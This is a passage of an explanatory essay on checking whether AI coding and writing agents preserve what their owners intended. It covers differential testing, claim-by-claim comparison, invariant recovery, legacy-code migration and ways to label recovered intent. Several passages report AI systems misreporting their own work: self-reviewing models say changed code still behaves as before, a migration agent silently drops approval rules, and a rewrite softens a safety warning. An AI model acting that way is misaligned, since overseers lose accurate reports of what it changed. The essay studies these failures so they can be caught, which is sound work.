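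On the benchmark, ARCTIC caught 26 of the 31 diffs with major drift and wrongly gave that label to 7 of the other 87, so 26 of its 33 warnings (79%) were right. Its warnings look reliable here, but more than a quarter of the benchmark's diffs had major drift, which must be far more than in ordinary work.

Suppose the true share is 2%. Among 10,000 diffs, the same rates would give:

| | Major drift | Everything else |
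|---|---|---|
| Diffs | 200 | 9,800 |
| Alarms | 168 (26/31) | 789 (7/87) |

Only 168 of the 957 alarms, or about 18%, would be right.

This calculation is only an illustration. The 2% is invented, and a rate based on seven false alarms is uncertain. The main problem is that the "everything else" in the benchmark is unlike everyday diffs. It includes 25 diffs with significant drift, the level easiest to confuse with major drift. If all seven false alarms came from those 25, and 3% of everyday diffs had significant drift, there would be only 84 false alarms among 10,000 diffs, and two thirds of all alarms would be right. Meta would have to check alarms from an ordinary week to know the real figure.

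In another Meta project, described in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that passed on the old version of the code and failed on a proposed new one. After filtering the results, they asked 41 engineers whether the difference was intended. Eight of the 41 alarms (19.5%) revealed real faults, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. A tool that is wrong four times out of five can therefore be worthwhile if its alarms are few, quick to judge and sometimes about something serious. If it raised hundreds of alarms a day, people would probably start dismissing them unread.

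### Errors that the author and the judge share

Comparing a change with the request can't reveal a misreading that the agent and the judge share. Suppose the owner wants every ticket number that appears more than once removed entirely, but the agent keeps one copy of each. A judge that reads the request as the agent did will find no drift.

Models are poor judges of finished code even when the requirements are written down. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that models were right only 53% of the time when asked whether an implementation was correct. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models convert Python 2 programs to Python 3 and review their own work. Overall they caught about 68% of the unintended changes in behaviour, though one model caught none of its own mistakes and the model that made the most caught all of its own. Several models correctly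 explained that division works differently in the two versions (7 divided by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3), but then said that the program still behaved as before.

Using a different model as the judge helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model.

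Adding more judges soon stops helping if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

Ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ 2.89). At the same correlation, a thousand would be worth fewer than five. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the problem may grow as models improve.

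Even fully independent judges would fail if they all read the same incomplete conversation. The judge needs information the agent didn't have, such as the bank's decision record or the supervisor's opinion. ARCTIC's plain-language description could be useful here even without a score, because a supervisor who reads "clerks can now reverse up to 50 fees at once" may well ask who approves the reversals.

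Even a little outside information helps. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. After an agent missed a mistake, its next request failed about twice as often. Without feedback, the agents ended with fully working code in 51% of the series. This rose to 59% when the agents received a message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and had one attempt at repair. The message came from hidden tests, which contained information the agents lacked. However, the repairs also increased the share of series in which an agent broke a working test, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

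### Running the old and new versions on the same inputs

A model's description of a diff may be wrong about what the code does. Running the old and new versions on the same inputs gives firmer evidence. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) counts a *behavioural difference* if the outputs differ, if only one version fails, or if both fail with different types of error.

Most changes are meant to alter something, so the differences still have to be compared with the request. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool that does this. Testora uses a model to write tests for the changed code, runs them on the old and new versions, and discards differences that don't recur. It then uses a model to judge whether the change's title, description and developers' messages account for each remaining difference.

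In one case, developers of the scientific library scipy extended a function to accept more kinds of data. For the same 14 numbers, the old version returned 2.3588 and the new one returned 2.5285. The description of the change gave no reason for the result to differ, so Testora reported the difference as unintended. The developers had already accepted the change without noticing the difference. In the evaluation, 58% of the differences Testora classified as unintended were in fact unintended, and it detected 60% of all the unintended differences.

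The tests also have to reach the changed code, which is often in an internal function that runs only under certain conditions. DiffTestGen traces the calls back to a function that users can call and tells the model which changed lines its tests missed. It exposed a difference in behavior in 78.2% of 463 changes. Many of these differences were intended, so this isn't the rate at which it found faults.

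A test writer that concentrates on the stated purpose of a change may overlook what should stay the same. A fix for dead video links in the video downloader yt-dlp checked each link first, but the check also rejected every working link. Testora tested dead links, as the description suggested, and missed the fault. ORION, presented in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), first lists which behaviour should change and which should not. Its list of what should not change included working links, so it tested one and found the fault.

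ORION reached an F1 score of up to 0.61 on 154 changes, half of them faulty, which was higher than the other tools tested on the full set. But a tool that called every change faulty would score 0.67, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so this score alone doesn't show that ORION is useful. Its results on 1,459 recently accepted changes are more convincing, because it led the researchers to nine reproducible faults, eight of which the projects' developers confirmed.

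All of these methods treat the old version as the standard, so they can't detect a misreading that was there from the start. They also have nothing to compare when a feature is new. The bank's page for bulk reversals has no earlier version, so a comparison can't reveal the missing approval check. Other losses occur only in situations that the tests don't create. When the shop's third agent shortened the wait between attempts, an ordinary payment still gave the same result, and only a simulated outage would have revealed the extra calls. Cleaning up the outputs can also hide a change. DiffTestGen removes timestamps because they differ on every run, so it could miss a change to the time of the clinic's reminders.

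### Comparing texts claim by claim

Nobody can run a report on test inputs, but the same idea works if someone lists what the original says and checks whether each item survives. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had a model list the claims in a paragraph and then classify each one in the revised version as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. Applied to the engineer's warning about the pump, the result might look like this:

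| Original | Polished version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The pump isn't safe above 60 degrees | "further evaluation at higher temperatures may be beneficial" | weakened |
| The limit is 60 degrees | "higher temperatures" | dropped |
| The seal failed | – | dropped |
| It failed in two of five tests | – | dropped |
| – | "the pump performs well overall" | added |

The last row is there because a list made only from the original can't reveal additions. Somebody has to make a second list from the revision and check it against the original.

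Liao and colleagues tested how consistent the classifications were on 762 claims. A second run of the same model agreed with the first on 87% of them, and two other models agreed on 73% and 81%. Two doctoral students then compared 58 of GPT-6 Astra's treatments of claims with the full papers. The model had classed 46 as retractions, but both students did so for only 18. They agreed that 48 of the claims had changed in some way, so the method seems better at finding a change than at classifying it. However, the model had already flagged most of the claims in this sample, so the comparison doesn't show how many changes the model missed.

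Both students considered 28 of the 48 changes to claims justified, often because the authors had overstated their results. The comparison can show an author which claims changed, but the author still has to decide whether each new claim is right.

Numbers are the easiest items to check, since an ordinary program can search for them. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) checked numbers this way in about 92,000 rewrites of scientific abstracts, produced by 23 model versions. Such a program looks for digits, so it would find the 60 in the engineer's sentence but not the "two of our five". It would also accept a number attached to the wrong quantity.

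Omissions are much harder for models to notice than additions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a single fact in complete notes of medical consultations, then had a model score both versions of each note against the transcript. Across eight ways of asking, the model gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when one was missing (guessing would give 50%). Omissions are probably harder to notice because a missing fact leaves no text for the model to examine.

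Repeating the question or rewording it didn't solve the problem. It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note:

| Check on a single note | Omissions caught | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score the whole note (best of the scored designs) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

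The single prompt is cheaper to run and catches more omissions, but the separate steps identify the missing fact. In the companion study *One note in three* (2026), the single prompt caught 58.9% of omissions graded critical. Even the best method misses most omissions and a large share of the serious ones. Both methods also fail when the note repeats the removed fact elsewhere. In the engineer's report, they could miss a warning that is gone from the operating instructions but remains in the summary.

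People don't provide a fixed standard either. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged whether rewritten claims kept their meaning. One found a changed meaning in 4.7% of the claims they judged, and another in 32.7%. The researchers didn't all judge the same claims, but a gap this wide suggests they also had different ideas of what counts as a change.

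The author should probably write the list before handing over the draft. The engineer knows that the limit, the seal failures and the number of tests must stay in the text, and checking three items by eye takes less than a minute. A model asked to list the claims afterwards may give "performs well overall" the same weight as the warning.

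## Recovering intent from existing code and records

The engineer can list what the report must keep because they wrote it, but many owners depend on software that nobody can explain any more. *COBOL*, a business language from 1959, still runs much of banking and government, and *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) notes that people have often modified these systems heavily without the original developers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and $749.9 million replacing one.

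An owner in this position can still look for evidence of the purpose in the program's running behaviour, its source code, its tests and its history, and can ask people who remember. (If conversations with a coding agent survive, a model can also infer intent from those, as ARCTIC does.)

### Rules inferred from running behaviour

Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe a tool that watches a program run and reports rules that held throughout. Such a rule is called an *invariant*. Suppose the online shop has a function that calculates discounts, and nobody remembers what limits it should respect. Daikon would work like this:

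1. It adds instructions to the program that record the values of variables whenever a function starts or finishes.
2. It proposes candidate rules by applying a fixed list of 75 patterns to those variables, such as "x is constant", "x is never zero", "x lies in a range" and "x is less than y".
3. It compares each candidate with the recorded values and drops any that a value contradicts.
4. It reports the remaining rules, apart from those that follow from other rules or that have too little evidence.

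Suppose it records these five orders:

| Order total | Discount |
|---|---|
| $30 | 0% |
| $80 | 5% |
| $150 | 10% |
| $400 | 20% |
| $900 | 20% |

The first order rules out "the discount is never zero", and the second rules out "the discount is constant". The rule that the discount is between 0 and 20% remains. So does "the discount is less than the order total", which is meaningless because it compares a percentage with dollars. Daikon can avoid some such rules if it has information about which variables are related.

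"Discount at most 20%" may be the shop's policy, or the shop may not have held a clearance sale that week. Daikon's statistical filter reports a rule only if it would be unlikely to hold by chance. In a simplified version, if every whole percentage from 0 to 100 were equally likely, the chance of five discounts all being 20% or less would be (21/101)⁵, or about 0.04%, so the rule would easily pass. But this calculation treats the orders as a random sample of everything the shop does, and orders from a week without a sale are not a random sample. Adding a thousand more orders from the same week would make the rule look more certain, but it would still be no more likely to be policy.

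In a real example from Ernst and colleagues, Daikon reported that a *stack*, a list from which a program always takes the newest item first, never contained an empty value. This was an accident of the test program, which had never added an empty value even though the stack allowed them. The researchers still consider the report useful because it exposes a gap in the tests.

A verifier can sometimes prove that a rule holds in every possible run. In experiments with Java programs, this worked for over 95% of Daikon's rules. A proof would show that the shop's program can never give more than 20%, not just that it didn't in the week Daikon observed. It still wouldn't show that the shop wants a limit, because the programmer may have entered the four discounts in use at the time and never thought about a maximum.

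### Rules proposed from the source code

Names and comments contain clues that recorded values lack. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) combined a language model's reading of the code with tests that run it to look for *class invariants*, rules that must hold before and after every public operation on a data structure. For example, in one kind of search tree, smaller values always go to the left and larger ones to the right.

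GPT-4o proposed invariants as small pieces of checking code. It also wrote sequences of operations to run, without expected results. ClassInvGen inserted each invariant at the start and end of every public operation and ran the sequences. If an invariant failed, GPT-4o had up to three attempts to repair it.

On nine standard data structures in C++, 77% of the proposed invariants passed a separate set of tests before this filtering, and all of them did afterwards. The researchers then gave Daikon the same sequences of operations. It produced 47 invariants that passed the separate tests, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that seven were wrong. One was that the elements of a list are always in increasing order. Both sets of tests happened to add elements in that order, so the second set couldn't reveal the error. Of the 40 correct invariants, 33 were of little use, such as that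 the number of elements is never negative.

The example of the sorted list also shows why a perfect pass rate is weak evidence by itself. The better evidence for ClassInvGen is that the researchers reviewed its surviving invariants and found them correct. The invariants also caught 118 of 1,057 deliberately planted faults that the ordinary tests had missed. The comparison still favours the model somewhat, because textbook data structures have well-known purposes that it learned in training. (Sun and colleagues also suspect that Daikon works less well with C++ than with Java.)

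The researchers also tried a 1,635-line component of Z3, a widely used solver. One of Z3's main authors sorted the 56 generated invariants into 11 that were correct and useful, five that were correct but of limited use, 16 that were correct but useless, two that were wrong, and 22 that were repeats. The 11 useful ones included both invariants that Z3's developers had written themselves, which the researchers had removed beforehand. This is a good result, but identifying the useful invariants required an expert.

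Business rules are harder to recover because they often depend on one company's decisions. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a telecom program that made an exception for customers with suspended accounts. The exception had been in use for fifteen years when a translation of the program dropped it. Nobody had written the rule down, and the new program compiled without it.

Ahmed and Galib's system has a model list such rules before any new code exists. Each entry includes the source lines, a label of "explicit" or "implicit", and a confidence of high, medium or low. On eight invented programs of up to 310 lines, the system recovered 92.3% of the rules on a reference list, but the new code it generated passed only 23% of the behaviour tests. They conclude that the bottleneck is writing the code, not finding the rules. That may not hold for real systems, because the test programs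 were short, their writers had put the rules in deliberately, and a model had helped to draft the reference list.

### What a migration left out

Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, tested a coding agent on a mall-management program that has been in use for over twenty years. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, translated 12 features from Visual Basic 6 to C# in a single pass without human feedback. The engineer who maintains the old system catalogued 160 business rules in its source code and checked which ones the C# version followed. A second engineer reviewed the same rules and agreed on 149 of them.

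| Complexity of the feature | Business rules | Preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 83% |
| Medium | 61 | 85% |
| High | 59 | 42% |
| All | 160 | 69% |

The agent in the study failed to preserve 100 rules and database operations. It implemented six of them incorrectly and left out the other 94, wholly or in part, although it had all the old code. It did well when the rules were together in one well-organised file and poorly when they were scattered. For instance, the old program hid invalid brands with a filter in the form that loads the list, and the agent missed that filter.

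One of the omissions closely resembles the bank's missing approval rule. In the old system, saving a large purchase request emailed the people who had to approve it, and the request stayed pending until they did. The new version saves the request without contacting anyone, so it no longer depends on their approval. A user trying the new form would see the request save successfully.

Newer models would probably miss fewer rules. But the researchers could measure the loss only because someone who knew the system had listed its rules. An owner without such an expert could ask several agents to catalogue the rules independently, but their lists might all omit the same scattered ones. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) also warns that a model can confidently produce a readable summary of COBOL code that completely misinterprets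 the business logic.

### Tests that freeze existing behaviour

Before rewriting a program, a team can run it on many inputs and save the results, then check that the new version reproduces them. These tests, often called *characterization tests*, don't require anyone to know what the program is for. They can catch a dropped approval step that nobody has listed, as long as one of the inputs triggers it.

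They also preserve mistakes, such as the shop's pointless retries after a declined card. Somebody has to decide that such behaviour is a mistake before leaving it out of the tests, and another part of the business may now depend on it.

In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) call such behaviour "broken-as-usual". Their team at American Express translates COBOL into Java and gives both versions the same inputs and the same simulated replies from databases and other systems. An ordinary program then compares which parts of the code ran, which outside systems they called and their final values. When no input reaches a part of the code, an agent makes the same change to both versions so that they run it. For a 4,114-line COBOL program, the two versions agreed in all 166 tests.

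The researchers say that agreement establishes "the truth of *compatibility*, not the truth of *semantics*", so the Java version inherits the old program's bugs. They recommend translating faithfully first and improving the program later, once people trust the new version. This separates the question of whether the translation changed something from the question of whether the old behaviour was right, which are hard to answer together.

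Two versions of a program can also agree in every test and still differ. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar comparison to a program of 33,429 lines. The comparison revealed 61 defects, and after repairs the two versions agreed in all 849 tests. The researchers then planted 450 faults in the Java code, and the comparison caught only 47.6% of them. It found every deleted write and every deleted call in code that the tests ran, but none of the faults in rounding and precision, which matter to a company that processes payments. The earlier paper had listed rounding among the differences its comparison could miss.

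### Translation between languages

Sometimes even the old program's behaviour doesn't settle what the new one should do. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a C function that takes a whole number *n* and returns *n* + 1. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated it into a Python function that returns *n* + 1.

On most computers, the largest number this C function can hold is 2,147,483,647. The C language doesn't define what happens if a program adds 1 to it. The result often wraps around to −2,147,483,648, but the program could also crash. Python returns 2,147,483,648.

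The right translation depends on what the author relied on. If the number never reaches the limit, the simple Python version is fine. If another part of the program needs the number to wrap around, the Python version has to reproduce that. The C code is the same in both cases. Running it at the limit would show what one compiler does, but not whether anyone relied on that behavior. A test that locks in the result could therefore turn incidental compiler behavior into a requirement.

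The problem remains with much newer models. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol translate C programs into Rust, then tried to prove each translation correct or find an input on which the two versions differ. Twenty of the differences came from this kind of overflow. The tool can show the owner the exact input, which makes it much easier to ask what the program was meant to do there, but the answer isn't in the C code.

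Another approach is to extract a specification from the old code and translate from that. *Beyond Source Code* (2026) prompts a model to state what the code guarantees rather than how, and to omit "incidental or low-level details". This is a sensible way to avoid copying the old structure, but the model then has to decide which details are incidental, and wrapping around at the limit looks incidental unless something depends on it.

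### A specification distilled from the Apollo code

A recovered specification can reveal a mistake in the code it came from. Garner (2026), in *A bug on the dark side of the Moon*, used Claude and the specification language Allium to reduce 130,000 lines of Apollo guidance code to 12,500 lines of specifications. In one specification, the program reserves the gyroscopes before adjusting them. The program must later release anything it reserves, so Claude traced every path that could follow the reservation and found that if the crew clamped the guidance platform during an adjustment, the program never released the gyroscopes.

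The inference was fairly safe because reserving equipment has a familiar purpose. Garner's account of the discovery was less reliable. Garner announced it on Hacker News under the title *We found an undocumented bug in the Apollo 11 guidance computer code* (2026). Mike Stewart, who led the restoration of an Apollo guidance computer, replied that the bug was real but that the Apollo engineers had already found it. They had numbered it L-1D-02 and fixed it between Apollo 14 and Apollo 15. Two copies of their report survive. Their fix, which is visible in the Apollo 15 code, also wakes any jobs waiting for the gyroscopes, which Garner's proposed repair didn't do.

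Garner had also imagined an astronaut alone behind the Moon, starting a new alignment and finding that the computer silently did nothing. Stewart pointed out that starting the new program would have released the gyroscopes. Another reader found that the script meant to demonstrate the failure only printed the expected result, and wrote a version that actually ran it. Garner corrected the article the next day.

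The demonstration shows that the method can find a real fault, which others have reproduced. Neither the article nor Garner's slides from June 2026 give the number of correct lines among the 12,500 or the number of faults the method misses. The slides also compare two responses to a request for a program that turns the spacecraft until the Moon is visible from the window. In one, the agent immediately writes 111 lines and picks a window itself. In the other, it first reads the existing programs, then asks which window to use, whether to keep following the Moon, and whether the crew must confirm the manoeuvre.

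### Project history and people's memories

The Apollo engineers' report settled a question that the Apollo 11 code couldn't. Commit messages and issue threads can do the same for an ordinary project. Suppose the clinic's change from midnight to ten o'clock links to a complaint from a patient who was woken by a reminder. That supports using the patient's local time but doesn't prove it, because the front desk may have chosen ten for its own reasons after the complaint. The history may also contain a later decision that replaced this one, or a reason that an agent invented when it wrote the commit message.

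People who worked on a program may know facts that no search would find. Trail of Bits describes a crash that an outside developer hit in Vendetect, its tool for detecting copied code. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a Python program's memory, and rewrote it. The tool then stopped crashing, but it also stopped producing output. The tool's author knew that, with the inputs it receives, the function could never call itself more than a few times. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, a difference the developer's computer ignored.

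Memory also fades. The author had written the function only months earlier, yet at first found Claude's explanation plausible. Failing tests and an attempt to reproduce the crash showed the explanation was wrong. An owner should therefore compare what people remember with the records and with what the program does.

### Marking recovered statements

Several purposes can fit the same code. A shop might limit payments to three attempts because the payment provider requires it, because each attempt costs money, or because customers won't wait any longer. Recovery therefore produces hypotheses for a person to confirm. A better model can generate more hypotheses and estimate which are likely, but it can't determine from the code which purpose the owner had in mind.

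A recovered statement should carry a label that shows what supports it:

| Label | Evidence | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | It held in every recorded run | No discount exceeded 20% |
| Built in | The code makes it happen | The program retries declined cards |
| Documented | A record from the time gives the reason | An old email mentions the provider's limit of 200 calls a minute |
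| Confirmed | Someone with authority over the purpose says it still applies | The head of payments confirms the limit |

The first two labels describe what the program does, and only the last two give direct evidence of what somebody wanted. AgentModernize's confidence levels reflect how clearly a rule could be extracted from the code, so they don't make this distinction. The pointless retries would probably get a high confidence level. A test for the retries adds little evidence that anyone wanted them if an agent wrote the test by looking at the code, as happened in the shop.

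Each unconfirmed statement also needs its source and a question that would settle it. As with TiCoder's tests, the most useful question is about a case where the possible purposes lead to different results. The clinic could ask its front desk when a patient three time zones away should get a reminder. Once somebody answers, the reason can go into a decision record. Until then, an agent should normally leave the behaviour unchanged and keep the statement labelled as unconfirmed, so that the next agent doesn't mistake a guess for something the owner asked for.
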